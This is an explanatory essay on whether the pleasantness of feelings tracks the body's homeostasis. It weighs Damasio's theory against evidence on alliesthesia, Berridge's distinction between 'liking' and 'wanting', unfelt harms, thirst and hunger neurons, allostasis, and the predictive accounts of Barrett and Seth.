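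Berridge found the effect in rats as well. He pumped milk or sugar solution into the mouths of 11 rats until they repeatedly refused it, which took about 30 millilitres, the equivalent of roughly seven litres for a person. Filling up on either food reduced their positive reactions to both. Reactions to sugar fell further after sugar than after milk, but for milk the difference was too small to be reliable. So a general effect of fullness and a specific effect of the food just eaten can add together, and in this experiment the general effect was larger. Berridge cautioned that such a large meal may have hidden the specific effect.

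Sensory-specific satiety may still serve the body indirectly by encouraging a varied diet. But that would make the pleasure useful on average without tying it to what the body needs at the time.

Cabanac (2020), in *Alliesthesia*, avoids the problem by calling sensory-specific satiety a synonym of negative alliesthesia, the kind in which pleasure falls. He now defines alliesthesia as a change in the pleasantness of any mental process, with examples from art, grammar, gambling and politics. Under this definition, alliesthesia no longer supports a link between pleasure and bodily need, because any change in pleasure counts, whatever caused it.

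Berridge's own research raises a different difficulty, because it separates "liking", the pleasure of a reward, from "wanting", its power to attract and motivate. He keeps the quotation marks because he measures both through behaviour and brain activity, and neither needs to be conscious. Rats eat more when part of their hypothalamus is electrically stimulated and less when their dopamine is depleted, but their signs of pleasure don't increase in the first case or decrease in the second. Berridge and Robinson (1998) concluded in *What is the role of dopamine in reward* that dopamine supports "wanting" and does not produce the pleasure itself. Their later review, *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, describes the brain systems for "wanting" as large and robust and those for "liking" as smaller and fragile.

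Much of the evidence that need increases pleasure may therefore show that it increases "wanting". The rats that rushed to the salt lever had not yet tasted salt in their new state, and Berridge thinks the dopamine recordings also measured "wanting". Rats will eat after a day without food, but Berridge found no sign that the food tasted better to them. The best evidence for a change in pleasure comes from rats' facial reactions to the taste of salt, and from people's ratings of temperature, where the desire to eat plays no part.

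Human studies of whether hunger makes food more pleasant have had mixed results. Berridge's 1991 paper mentions two failures to find the effect after people drank glucose, but also many successful replications. In *Prandial States Modify the Reactivity of the Gustatory Cortex*, 15 volunteers tasted a sugar solution before and after a meal, and when they had fasted instead. Hunger and wanting rose with fasting and fell with food, but ratings of how much they liked the solution and how strong it tasted did not change significantly. With so few people and a strict statistical threshold, the study could have missed a modest effect. *Fasting for 24 Hours Heightens Reward from Food and Food-Related Cues* favours an effect of hunger, but the researchers measured people's motivation to obtain food as well as their liking for it.

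The result about dieting is also in doubt. *Diet induced weight loss accelerates onset of negative alliesthesia in obese women* describes an experiment in which women had a caramel or a small sweet drink every three minutes until it became unpleasant. This happened sooner after they had lost weight. If the body defends a fixed weight and pleasure depends on how far a person is below it, the sweets should have stayed pleasant for longer, as in the 1971 study. Either the weight the body defends can change, or dieting affects the pleasure of sweetness for some other reason.

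Habit can also hide a change in what the body needs. According to SSIB, the psychologist P. T. Young found that a rat used to choosing one food may keep choosing it after a deficiency has changed its preference, and that the new preference appears only when the rat faces a new choice. Habit could also explain some failures to find alliesthesia, but if so, choice is a poor measure of pleasure in the experiments that did find it too.

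### Depending on need and perceiving it

Even a perfect correlation between need and pleasure would not show that pleasure is a perception of need. A lamp looks brighter to people who have been sitting in the dark because their eyes have become more sensitive, but they are seeing the lamp, not their eyes. Similarly, hunger might make the brain respond more favourably to sugar. The pleasure would then be about the sugar, and the body's state would only be one of its causes.

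Some evidence from the brain fits this reading. Guest, Grabenhorst and Rolls (2007) summarise earlier findings that the primary taste cortex, which lies partly in the insula, encodes what a taste is and how strong it is. Activity in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, tracks how pleasant the taste is and falls as the animal or person becomes full. If so, the body's condition affects the value of a taste at a later stage of processing than the one that encodes the taste itself. This doesn't show that the orbitofrontal cortex contains a perception of the body.

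Damasio and Carvalho can reply that they never claimed the taste of sugar is a body map. They think things in the outside world get their valence from the state of the body, so they should expect alliesthesia. But a theory in which the brain adjusts the value of food without anyone feeling the body's state predicts the same results. So does Keramati and Gutkin's model, whose simulated animals need no feelings.

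Damasio's theory is mainly about feelings of the body's own state, such as hunger, cold and fullness, but Cabanac's volunteers rated things from outside the body, namely sugar, orange syrup and water on the hand. Their pleasure in these things could change while the feeling of hunger, cold or fullness had a valence of its own. To test the valence of homeostatic feelings, researchers would have to ask people how their own bodies felt.

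## Does good or bad feeling signal whether homeostasis is going well?

The experiments with sugar, warmth and salt show that the body's needs change how pleasant some things outside it are, but Damasio's claim about valence mainly concerns the body's own condition. He and Carvalho think feelings get their valence from body states, which are good or bad for an organism whether or not it feels anything, as wilting is bad for a plant.

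Defining feelings as experiences of the body doesn't imply that they are pleasant when the body is doing well and unpleasant when it is doing badly. A scan of a tumour represents something very bad for the patient, but the scan itself is not unpleasant. A nervous system could in principle represent a dangerous temperature just as neutrally. The match between feelings and the body's condition therefore needs evidence. Nautilus' *Why Your Biology Runs on Feelings*, which sets out Damasio's account, calls this match "a verified fact". Whether it has been verified depends partly on what "doing well" means.

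### Level, direction and expectation

Suppose D measures how far the body is outside its healthy range, so that D is zero for a body within the range. R is the rate at which D is falling, and R₀ is the rate at which the person expects it to fall. The valence of a feeling, V, could then depend on at least three things:

Level: V = −D

Direction: V = R

Expectation: V = R − R₀

On the level reading, a feeling is as bad as the body's condition. Damasio and Carvalho come closest to this when they describe valence as the direction and intensity of a deviation from balance. By "direction" they mean positive or negative, not which way the body is moving. Singer and Damasio also write of deviations from balance, and count satiety and well-being as positive ones. But this formula can't produce a positive value, because a body can't do better than having no deviation. To include well-being, the level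 reading needs a second scale for how well a body is doing within its healthy range. It isn't clear what that scale would measure, since blood sugar of 100 milligrams per decilitre is not obviously better than 85 and doesn't feel better.

On the direction reading, a feeling is good while the body's condition is improving, however bad that condition is. *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* restates Damasio in similar terms, but the improvement it describes is in the chances of surviving and reproducing. It then defines pleasure as a fall in expected uncertainty and unpleasure as a rise.

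The psychologists Charles Carver and Michael Scheier proposed the expectation reading in 1990, for goals in general and not specifically for homeostasis. They think people monitor how fast they are approaching a goal and compare this speed with a standard. Bad feelings arise when progress is too slow, and prompt more effort. Good feelings arise when progress is faster than necessary, so the person can ease off and attend to something else. Their 1998 book, *On the Self-Regulation of Behavior*, gives the example of medical school, where a student who learns more every week is still failing if the course moves faster. The standard may come from the school, from comparison with others or from the student, but it affects the student's feelings only once the student adopts it. *A Bayesian framework for happiness, health, and psychological well-being* brings the idea closer to the body by treating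 happiness as a felt signal that regulation is going better than expected without using too much energy.

Joffily and Coricelli (2013), in *Emotional Valence and the Free-Energy Principle*, combine direction with expectation. They use a quantity called free energy, which sets an upper limit on how surprising an agent's sensations are, given its model of what causes them. Under simplifying assumptions, minimising it amounts to minimising the error between the sensations the agent predicted and those it received. If F is free energy, then:

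V = −dF/dt

Valence is positive while free energy falls and negative while it rises. An agent feels hope when free energy is falling faster and faster, and happiness when the fall is slowing down. It feels fear when free energy is rising faster and faster, and unhappiness when the rise is slowing down. Relief comes when a rise turns into a fall, and disappointment when a fall turns into a rise. *How mood tunes prediction* extends the idea to mood, proposing that someone who says their day is going badly is expressing an expectation about how free energy will change.

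Free energy measures how far an animal is from what it expects, whereas D measures how far it is from health, so the two agree only if the animal expects to be healthy. Joffily and Coricelli note that a rabbit would be less likely to survive if it expected to meet foxes.

### A starving walker eats

Suppose the walker gets lost, goes two days without food, and is 10 units short of energy. The walker then reaches a hut, expecting a stew that would replace 2 units a minute, and gets a thin soup that replaces 1. For simplicity, assume that each spoonful reaches the blood immediately, which real food does not. The three readings give these values:

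| Moment | Level | Direction | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reaching the hut, with steady hunger and no food in prospect | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| After five minutes of soup | −5 | +1 | −1 |
| After ten minutes, with the deficit gone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Steady hunger before the meal feels bad, and only the level reading predicts this. On the direction reading, and on Joffily and Coricelli's, an unchanging condition is neutral however bad it is, so a backache that has stayed the same for ten years should not be unpleasant. Carver and Scheier could say the ache is unpleasant because the sufferer expects to recover but isn't recovering. But then it should stop being unpleasant once the sufferer gives up hope of a cure, and people who have given up hope still find their pain unpleasant.

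The direction reading best explains how the walker feels halfway through the soup. Most very hungry people enjoy eating, but the level reading implies that the walker only feels less bad than before. The direction reading also fits Cabanac's finding that warmth and cold are most pleasant while they are correcting a disturbance. The expectation reading accounts for the walker's disappointment with the soup.

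As the formulas stand, none of the readings predicts the contentment that follows a good meal. The level reading also has trouble explaining how people feel on ordinary days. In Nautilus' *Antonio Damasio Tells Us Why Pain Is Necessary*, Damasio says that the machinery of life is either reasonably efficient or inefficient, "which is most often the case", and that organisms with nervous systems form images of these states. If he meant this literally, people should feel bad most of the time, but in surveys most people say they are fairly happy.

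The walker may well feel hunger that still hurts, pleasure in the soup and disappointment that it isn't stew, all at once. Joffily and Coricelli allow for this because they calculate free energy separately at each level of the brain's model, so the same sensation can be good at one level and bad at another. Damasio could similarly say that hunger reflects the body's current state, while the pleasure of eating reflects whether that state is improving or worsening. "Valence tracks homeostasis" would then be several claims, each needing its own evidence.

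Ransom (2020) raises a different problem for Joffily and Coricelli. She argues that defining valence as a rate of change cannot explain why people attend to things they associate with reward or punishment even when they don't expect those things to provide reliable information. The objection also matters for Damasio if he adopts the direction reading, since a walker who sees a bear is alarmed whether or not the walker's body has begun to change.

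### Harm that people do not feel

Singer and Damasio list hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen, among the disturbances that people feel as unpleasant, but most of the distress of suffocation comes from carbon dioxide. When someone stops breathing, carbon dioxide builds up and makes the blood more acidic, and sensors in the brainstem trigger an increasingly desperate urge to breathe.

Someone who breathes pure nitrogen continues to exhale carbon dioxide, so they don't feel the urge to breathe. They may feel light-headed or even cheerful before they faint, often within seconds. Workers have died after entering tanks full of nitrogen without noticing anything wrong. Swimmers who breathe hard before a long dive can also black out underwater before feeling any need to surface, because the extra breaths remove carbon dioxide but add very little oxygen. In these cases oxygen is too low, falling, and lower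 than the person expects, so all three readings predict a bad feeling.

Carbon monoxide binds to haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, more than 200 times as tightly as oxygen does. Sensors in the neck arteries respond mainly to the oxygen dissolved in the blood, which stays close to normal while the amount bound to haemoglobin drops. Victims often have a headache and feel sick, but they can easily mistake this for flu, and it doesn't make them desperate for fresh air.

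High blood pressure usually causes no feeling at all, though over years it damages the heart, kidneys and brain. The nerve endings that detect pressure in the arteries adjust to the higher level within days, and the body then maintains that level.

Damasio and Carvalho expect people to feel only the more severe disturbances, but high blood pressure does more harm over a lifetime than most of the things people feel. They suggest that a stronger disturbance makes more fibres from the same part of the body fire together, and that people feel it when enough of them do. If so, a disturbance is severe enough to feel when it excites nerves strongly, which may have little to do with how dangerous it is.

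A defender of Damasio can reply that feelings track a few variables rather than homeostasis as a whole, and that these variables were good proxies for the body's condition where the species evolved. A land animal that was short of oxygen nearly always had too much carbon dioxide as well, because its ancestors never breathed pure nitrogen, which deprives the body of oxygen without raising carbon dioxide. High blood pressure is rare in small societies that eat little salt, and it mostly kills people after they have had their children.

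If researchers choose the proxies after finding out what people feel, this reply can explain any result. But it also makes predictions about species that evolved under other conditions. Seals repeatedly run low on oxygen underwater, so a seal that relied on carbon dioxide alone to tell when to surface would often be in danger. In a 2025 study, McKnight and colleagues changed the air that grey seals breathed between dives. The seals made shorter dives when the air had less oxygen, but extra carbon dioxide did not change dive length. This is what the reply predicts, though the experiment measured when the seals surfaced, not what they felt.

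Carbon monoxide is harder to explain this way. People have lit fires in enclosed shelters for a very long time, so the gas, unlike tanks of nitrogen, isn't new to the species. Perhaps it killed too few people to affect our evolution, but this is hard to check.

### Pleasure that does the body no good

A zero-calorie drink tastes good but supplies no energy. The reply that pleasure tracks a proxy for energy works well here, since almost everything sweet that our ancestors ate contained sugar. It also predicts that the pleasure should fade if the brain learns that a particular sweet taste brings no energy. If the pleasure never faded, feeling would depend only on the ancestral proxy, with no correction from the body.

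Heroin and cocaine produce intense pleasure while they damage the body. Damasio's account allows for this in two ways. First, he and Carvalho write that the goals of homeostasis can become attached through learning to things such as money, power and drugs. Second, drugs can act directly on the signal. Heroin activates receptors that normally respond to the body's own opioids, so the brain behaves as if something good had happened. Feelings can still normally signal the body's state, just as a fuel gauge measures fuel even though a magnet can make it misread.

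The comparison to a fuel gauge helps only if we have independent evidence that pleasure normally tracks the body's state. For opioids, there is some. Drugs that block opioid receptors tend to make people rate food as less pleasant, which suggests that the system heroin acts on normally plays a role in eating. Without such evidence, saying that the drug acts on the signal would only restate the mismatch between the feeling and the body's state.

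Damasio and Carvalho describe depression, addiction and intractable pain as pathologies of feeling. Calling a feeling pathological requires some sign of malfunction besides its mismatch with the body's state. In some chronic pain, doctors can find damaged nerves that fire without a stimulus. Nobody has identified an equivalent fault in depression with much confidence, so it would be circular to call a physically healthy person's despair a faulty reading of homeostasis.

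### Pain that helps

People born unable to feel pain burn themselves, break bones without noticing and often die young. Pain is therefore good for the body although it feels bad. The bad feeling still matches the body's state, because it occurs when something is wrong, and its unpleasantness can make it useful. A sprained ankle hurts because it is damaged, and the pain protects it.

The example does show that Damasio's definitions need some care. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll for Preposterous Universe, he tied valence to whether a feeling helps life continue and go well. Taken literally, this would make the ankle pain pleasant, since it keeps the walker alive. He presumably meant that valence depends on whether the bodily state the feeling represents is good for life in this way.

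Recovery causes more difficulty, at least for the direction reading, because an injured joint can stay swollen and sore for days while it heals. The level reading fits this case better, since the joint is still damaged. Childbirth is a problem for both readings. Labour can be among the worst pains a person ever feels, even when the mother's body is doing exactly what it should. A defender might point out that giving birth is dangerous and strains the tissues, but then a process that is normal, necessary and going well can still count as bad for homeostasis.

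### Grief, music and ideas

Someone whose friend has just died may feel terrible despite being warm, fed and free of disease. Damasio's answer to this objection is that social emotions change the body. Bad news raises blood pressure, disturbs the rhythm of the heart, slows breathing and brings tears. According to Nautilus, the stress of sadness also activates the hypothalamus and pituitary gland, which leads to the release of molecules that damage blood vessels and muscles. Love and friendship, on the other hand, can make homeostasis more efficient.

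A grieving body is in a worse state, but the size of the feeling doesn't match the size of the disturbance. A hard run raises heart rate and blood pressure more than most bad news does, and many runners enjoy it. The brain must also class a death as bad before it sets off the stress, so grief seems to get its valence from that judgement rather than from the bodily changes that follow.

*Levels of Emotional Awareness* describes an evolutionary link instead. Meeting a need that promotes survival feels good, and failing to meet it feels bad. Emotions then extend this capacity to encounters with the world, including other people. This could well be true, but it concerns where the capacity came from. The unpleasantness of grief might have evolved from that of hunger and still indicate the loss of a friend rather than a fault in the body.

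If Damasio's reply means that the bodily changes make grief unpleasant, it can be tested. Reducing those changes should make grief less painful to a similar degree. Evidence from people with spinal injuries, who receive fewer signals from their bodies, is mixed. If the reply means only that grief involves the body in some way, it is almost certainly true but does not distinguish Damasio's theory from its rivals.

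Musical pleasure is hard to explain through homeostasis, even for writers who favour that approach. Reybrouck, Podlipniak and Welch (2021), in *Music Listening and Homeostatic Regulation*, treat listening as a way of coping with sounds, in which people seek beneficial sounds and avoid harmful ones. They note that the brain areas that respond to art overlap with those that assess food and possible mates. Yet they distinguish pleasure, which comes from satisfying needs such as hunger, sex and bodily comfort, from enjoyment, which goes "beyond the limits of homeostasis". Their examples of enjoyment are an artistic performance, a stimulating conversation and an athletic event. If they are right, Damasio's claim applies to only some good feelings.

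The overlap between brain areas doesn't settle the matter, because the same area could evaluate both music and food without processing music as if it were food. Reybrouck and colleagues also mention another explanation, that people enjoy music partly because of how it meets or violates their expectations. This is closer to Joffily and Coricelli's view than to the idea that pleasure signals the body's return to its healthy range.

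Solving a problem feels good too, and James had already set this pleasure aside as an exception to his theory. *Metacognitive Feelings* (Fernández Velasco and Loev, 2024) discusses a range of such feelings, including the feeling of knowing an answer and the frustration of having a word on the tip of one's tongue. A quiz contestant may press the buzzer because the answer feels available, before they can say it. In one study the paper cites, people saw sets of three words, some with a hidden link, such as "salt", "deep" and "foam", which all suggest the sea. The linked sets increased activity in a smiling muscle and reduced it in a frowning muscle.

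Bodily signals seem to influence these feelings. In another study, when researchers vibrated people's seats too faintly to notice as an item appeared in a memory test, people were more likely to judge that they had seen the item before, whether or not they had. Fernández Velasco and Loev propose that the brain uses changes in the body as cues to how well a mental process is going, and that how good or bad the feeling is corresponds to how fast the brain expects to reduce its errors.

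On this account, as on Damasio's, the body contributes to the feeling, but the valence concerns a memory or a puzzle rather than the body's state. Someone could therefore accept that feelings depend on body maps and still reject the claim that their valence tracks homeostasis. Damasio and Carvalho exclude intuitions from their definition of feeling, so they could answer that such experiences are not feelings in their sense. But the frustration of failing to recall a word is unpleasant whatever we call it, and its unpleasantness then has a source other than homeostasis.

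Damasio usually answers such cases by broadening what counts as homeostasis. *Embodied understanding* quotes him as writing that value relates "directly or indirectly" to survival, and in humans also to the quality of survival, in the form of well-being. Almost any pleasure relates indirectly to survival, since music brings people together and curiosity helps them find food. Including well-being makes the claim even harder to test, because if well-being is a feeling, it is circular to say that good feelings accompany it. To avoid this, Damasio would have to measure the quality of life regulation without asking people how they feel, for example through blood chemistry, immune function or later health.

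### Report, command or correlation

Even when valence does follow the body's condition, views differ on what the connection is. Damasio's language suggests that feelings represent that condition. *Does Separating Intentionality From Mental Representation Imply Radical Enactivism?* quotes him as saying that neurons are "about" the body and literally map it. Philosophers such as Michael Tye hold a related view of pain, in which an unpleasant pain represents a bodily disturbance as bad for the person.

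If valence represents the state of the body, it can be wrong, and mismatches between the two are errors. The calm of someone breathing nitrogen then misrepresents their body's state, as does the euphoria of heroin. But defenders of this view have to explain why air hunger represents danger to the body and not just high carbon dioxide. If it represents only carbon dioxide, the person breathing nitrogen has no false feeling, because their carbon dioxide is normal. Defenders can say that a feeling represents whatever it evolved to indicate, but air hunger evolved to indicate both, signaling danger by tracking carbon dioxide.

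Hilla Jacobson and other philosophers use painkillers to object to the view that the unpleasantness of pain is just a report that the body is in a bad state. Someone with a sprained ankle has an obvious reason to take a painkiller, even though it does nothing for the ankle. If the unpleasantness were just a report, the painkiller would only suppress that report, which seems a strange thing to want. Also, a patient who learns from a doctor that their blood pressure is dangerously high has an accurate representation of something bad in the body, but that representation doesn't hurt.

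The philosopher Colin Klein thinks that pains are commands. Pain in an ankle means something like "don't put weight on this", and thirst means "drink". Commands can be helpful or unhelpful, but not true or false. This view fits fairly well with what people do and don't feel. Our ancestors could do something about thirst, cold or an injured foot, but no deliberate action would have lowered their blood pressure within the next hour, so a feeling demanding one would have been useless. Klein's view also agrees with Damasio's idea that feelings exist so that voluntary behaviour can help regulate the body.

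Contentment is harder to describe as a command, since it seems to command nothing, except perhaps more of the same. Some pains also command nothing that would help, as when someone in agony from a kidney stone can't find a position that eases it. And a command need not be unpleasant, since people follow road signs without suffering. Luca Barlassina and Max Khan Hayward therefore suggest that an unpleasant experience commands less of itself and a pleasant one commands more of itself. This explains why people take painkillers, but it makes valence a matter of the experience, with no necessary link to the body's condition.

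Fernández Velasco and Loev think feelings both describe a situation and direct action. Many simple signals do both. Damasio might accept this, since he says feelings represent the body and guide the animal, but this leaves open whether the describing or the directing makes a feeling good or bad.

The evidence can be explained by a weaker claim than either view, that pleasant feelings tended to accompany what helped our ancestors and unpleasant ones what harmed them. Such a link could evolve without being accurate. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse compares defences such as fear and vomiting to a smoke detector, which should go off too often because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed fire. If he is right, people should feel afraid, sick or in pain more often than their bodies are in danger, even when these defences are working normally.

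Selection also acts on how many descendants an animal leaves, which is not the same as how well it maintains homeostasis. Sex uses energy and spreads disease, and raising children exhausts parents, but people enjoy sex and often enjoy raising children. Damasio and Carvalho count libido and care of offspring among the drives, although neither restores a parent's internal chemistry. When a mother hears her baby crying, she feels distress and her heart rate rises, but the baby is the one who needs something, and her own body is in its healthy range.

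## Do feelings report the body's present state or its predicted needs?

A runner's heart speeds up on the starting line, before the muscles need more blood, because the brain is preparing the body for the race. In Damasio's account, a feeling such as thirst signals a disturbance that has already happened. If the brain regulates the body ahead of time, some feelings may depend instead on what the brain expects the body to need.

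### Blood pressure through the day

The neuroscientist Peter Sterling and the biologist Joseph Eyer called this kind of regulation allostasis, meaning "stability through change". In *Allostasis* (1988), they used the idea to explain illnesses that follow long periods of arousal, such as high blood pressure. Sterling describes the idea's origin in his chapter of Schulkin's (2004) collection, *Allostasis, Homeostasis, and the Costs of Physiological Adaptation*. While canvassing in Black neighbourhoods of Cleveland in the mid-1960s, he met many people partly paralysed by strokes, which was rare in his own community. Eyer had found that strokes, heart disease and high blood pressure tend to accompany migration, unemployment, segregation and divorce. None of these directly injures a kidney or an artery, so he and Sterling looked for a route through the brain.

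Proponents of allostasis rejected the model in which the body corrects departures from a set point after they occur. In allostasis, the brain uses past experience to predict what level of a variable such as blood pressure the body will need, and adjusts the variable to that level, overriding local feedback if necessary.

Sterling's main illustration is a 24-hour record of one man's blood pressure, measured every five minutes. The first number in each reading is the pressure when the heart contracts, and the second is the pressure between beats. The man's pressure stayed around 110/70 for two hours, fell to 80/50 as he dozed in a lecture, and jumped to 150/70 when somebody jabbed him with a pin. It returned to 80/50 once he recognised the prank. It reached 170/90 during sex, dropped to about 70/40 in sleep, and rose steeply in the morning. The pressure spent about as much time above its steady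 daytime level as below it. Sterling concludes that this level was the one the man needed most often, not one his body was working to maintain.

The record shows that pressure varies, but it is weaker evidence of prediction. The man's pressure jumped in reaction to the pin. The jump was anticipatory because his muscles did not yet need more blood, and would have needed it only if he had had to fight or run. Feedback also keeps working throughout. One feedback loop slows the heart when pressure rises. If it kept holding pressure at 110/70, it would work against someone who had just started to run, so the brain changes the loop's target. In a later review, *Allostasis* (2012), Sterling accepts that such feedback is everywhere but argues that it is too inefficient to be the main mechanism. Sterling explains in *Predictive regulation and human design* (2018) that prediction makes errors smaller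 and rarer. For example, the body's internal clocks prepare the liver before meals and the muscles before exercise.

The brain can also change the body when there is no physical demand. Sterling describes interviews at a Philadelphia clinic in which two diabetic children, Dede and Violet, first watched through a one-way mirror as their parents argued. When the children joined them, each parent tried to win Dede over, while Violet stayed out of it. The level of fatty acids in Dede's blood rose far above everyone else's. One family can't show how common this is, but the case shows why feelings can be hard to interpret. If Dede felt bad, the feeling may have represented Dede's body accurately, even though the brain had put the body in that state because of a quarrel.

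### Is this still homeostasis?

Sterling wants allostasis to replace homeostasis. Ramsay and Woods (2014) reply in *Clarifying the Roles of Homeostasis and Allostasis in Physiological Regulation* that neither Bernard nor Cannon believed in fixed set points, much as Bechtel and Bich do. But Ramsay and Woods acknowledge that Cannon never discussed whether animals learn to expect a disturbance and act before it comes, and they would add this learned anticipation to the concept of homeostasis. Bich and Menatti (2025), in *Homeostasis and Health*, also interpret homeostasis as more than error correction, and define health by the capacity to change.

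Researchers have to find out which changes in the body are errors and which are preparations. Ramsay and Woods give the example of blood sugar, which often dips just before a meal. If the dip is a shortage that triggers eating, hunger signals a deficit. But animals that expect a meal release insulin early, which lowers their blood sugar so that it rises less when they eat. In that case the dip prepares the body for food, and the hunger that accompanies it doesn't show that the body has run short.

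Damasio's concept of homeostasis is wider than the one Sterling criticizes. In *The Strange Order of Things* (2018), he argues that regulation restores balance but also lets organisms flourish and extends their lives into the future. He and Sterling therefore largely agree about what regulation is for, and differ more about when feeling arises. Damasio connects feelings with anticipation, since an animal that has been thirsty can learn to stay near water. But the thirst in that example concerns the present, and the animal later uses it to predict. In an allostatic theory of feeling, the prediction comes first and shapes the feeling. Damasio's broad definition is compatible with this claim but does not include it.

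### Thirst ends before the blood recovers

Suppose the walker needs a litre of water and drinks 200 millilitres a minute, and each mouthful takes ten minutes to reach the blood. If thirst lasted until the blood had recovered, the walker would drink for 15 minutes and swallow three litres. Animals stop at about the right amount, long before they have absorbed most of the water.

Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues (2016), in *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking*, found part of the explanation in the subfornical organ, which senses the blood directly. They made thirst-promoting neurons there glow when active and recorded the glow through an optical fibre in awake mice. The neurons did monitor the blood, responding when the researchers injected salt and when blood volume or pressure fell. A night without water made them very active.

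When five of these thirsty mice got water, the neurons' activity began to fall at the first lick and levelled off whenever a mouse paused. The mice kept drinking until the activity reached its normal level, then stopped. Blood samples were still as concentrated five minutes after the water arrived as they had been before. In another test, dehydrated mice stopped drinking when the researchers used light to silence the neurons, and started again about two minutes after the light went off.

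Neither the sight of water nor hundreds of licks at an empty bottle quietened the thirst neurons. Cold water reduced their activity more per lick than warm water, and a piece of cold, dry metal in the mouth reduced it without any water. Strong salt solution quietened the neurons as quickly as water did, but after about a minute their activity climbed again. The mouth seems to supply an early estimate and the gut a later check. Other experiments in mice have since traced the gut's check to sensors that signal through the vagus nerve.

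Eating has the opposite effect. The neurons became more active as soon as hungry mice began to eat, and the activity levelled off within 15 minutes, before the food had made the blood more concentrated. *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) reports that two neural circuits also adjust the release of vasopressin, the hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, when an animal eats or drinks, before its blood changes. Mice also drink more just before they sleep, although they aren't short of water. *Circadian Rhythms of the Hypothalamus* links this anticipatory thirst to neurons of the body clock that signal to another of the brain's detectors of blood concentration.

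These results change the last step of the thirst loop. Damasio and Carvalho's loop includes a way to detect that a correction is complete, but the mice stopped drinking while the correction was still under way.

Mice can't say whether they still feel thirsty, so their neurons provide only indirect evidence about feeling, though the review *Thirst and Drinking Paradigms* cites evidence that activity in certain neurons is proportional to how unpleasant thirst is. Evidence from people is more direct. In 1999 Denton and colleagues made volunteers thirsty by infusing salt solution into their veins, then let them drink as much as they wanted. Their thirst disappeared within minutes, while the salt concentration of their blood was still raised.

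Thirst signals reflect how much water is in the mouth and stomach now, and Cannon traced thirst to a dry mouth. But these signals are useful because the brain uses them to predict what the blood will soon be like. That prediction can be wrong. A cold, dry piece of metal in the mouth can ease thirst but leaves the body just as short of water.

### Hunger neurons and the sight of food

Hunger neurons seem to respond even earlier. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, used the same recording method on AgRP neurons, the cells in the hypothalamus that ghrelin excites and that promote eating. When the researchers put a food pellet in the cage with mice that had fasted overnight (ten in all), the signal from these neurons began to fall at once and was 37% lower within five minutes. About 96% of the fall came before the first bite.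 A rubber stopper the size of a pellet had almost no effect.

The neurons' response depended on the food and on the mouse's hunger. Peanut butter reduced their activity more than ordinary pellets did, and it had an effect even in mice that had eaten freely, whose neurons did not respond to pellets. Peanut butter in a container that the mice could not open had a weaker effect. Its smell alone had a small effect that wore off within eight minutes. When the researchers removed accessible food after two minutes, the activity rose again, much more slowly than it had fallen. Chen and colleagues concluded that the neurons adjust in advance to the meal an animal is likely to get.

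Fibre recordings average over many cells, so some neurons might behave differently. *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* reports recordings from individual neurons in awake mice, which confirm the overall pattern. Firing changed slowly with the animal's need for energy and also within minutes or seconds of food cues.

When the mice saw the pellet, their AgRP neurons, which promote eating, almost returned to their resting state. Betley and colleagues (2015) found that mice avoid flavours and places that they associate with artificial activation of these neurons, which suggests that the activity is unpleasant. But the mice may not have felt less hungry when the activity fell, since they went on to eat, and people who smell dinner usually feel hungrier.

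Chen and colleagues suggest that the activity mainly drives the search for food, and that finding food ends the search. They also consider another possibility, that finding food briefly relieves hunger and animals learn to eat because the hunger returns if they don't. Because both ideas fit the recordings, the recordings show that the brain's regulation of eating anticipates changes in the body, but not that the feeling of hunger does. The case for an anticipatory feeling is stronger for thirst, where human reports and the mouse recordings agree.

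### Barrett and Seth

Sterling says little about feeling. He suggests that when something turns out better than predicted, people experience the resulting pulse of dopamine as a brief satisfaction, though Berridge's work casts doubt on whether dopamine produces pleasure. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and the neuroscientist Anil Seth have proposed fuller theories of feeling as a product of prediction.

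Barrett thinks the brain's most basic task is to manage a "body budget" of resources such as energy, water and salt. In 2015, Barrett and W. Kyle Simmons proposed that regions including the cingulate cortex and the front of the insula send commands to the organs and, at the same time, send regions further back in the insula a prediction of the signals the body should return. Interoceptive signals then confirm or correct the prediction. Barrett describes affect, the pleasant or unpleasant, calm or agitated tone of experience, as a rough summary of how the budget is going.

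People can't tell from affect alone what caused it. In *How Emotions Are Made* (2017), Barrett describes a date on which her face flushed and her stomach fluttered. She decided that she must be attracted to the man, but she had flu. In her view, emotions arise when the brain uses concepts learned from experience to categorise affect, so the same fluttering can be felt as attraction, dread or illness.

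Barrett's account conflicts with Damasio's in more than its timing. Damasio thinks fear is an innate set of bodily actions that people then feel, whereas Barrett thinks there is no standard set. In 2018 her group combined 202 studies of heart rate, sweating and other bodily changes, and found no consistent pattern that identified each emotion. Friedman had earlier judged that the evidence favoured such patterns, and the two sides still disagree. But the brain could predict the body's needs even if fear is innate, so Barrett's two claims need separate evidence.

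In *Being You* (2021), Seth, of the University of Sussex, describes all perception as the brain's best guess about the causes of its sensory signals, and emotions and moods as best guesses about signals from inside the body. The brain perceives some things in order to control them, he argues, and may not need an accurate picture of them. Someone can catch a ball by running so that it stays at a suitable angle in view, without calculating where it will land. Likewise, the brain can keep blood pressure within bounds without knowing the pressure itself. Seth thinks this explains why a feeling can be good or bad but, unlike a coffee cup, has no shape or hidden back. Beneath particular emotions he places a formless feeling of being alive, close to what Damasio called primordial feeling, which is one of his reasons for doubting that computers could be conscious.

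Some experiments suggest that feelings depend on the brain's guesses about the body. Iodice and colleagues (2019) had people pedal an exercise bike while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. They reported more effort when the sound was faster than their actual heartbeat. Marañón's finding that an injection of adrenaline rarely made patients afraid when they had no reason to expect danger also fits this view. But the cyclists rated their effort on a scale, so the sound may have changed their judgement without changing the feeling.

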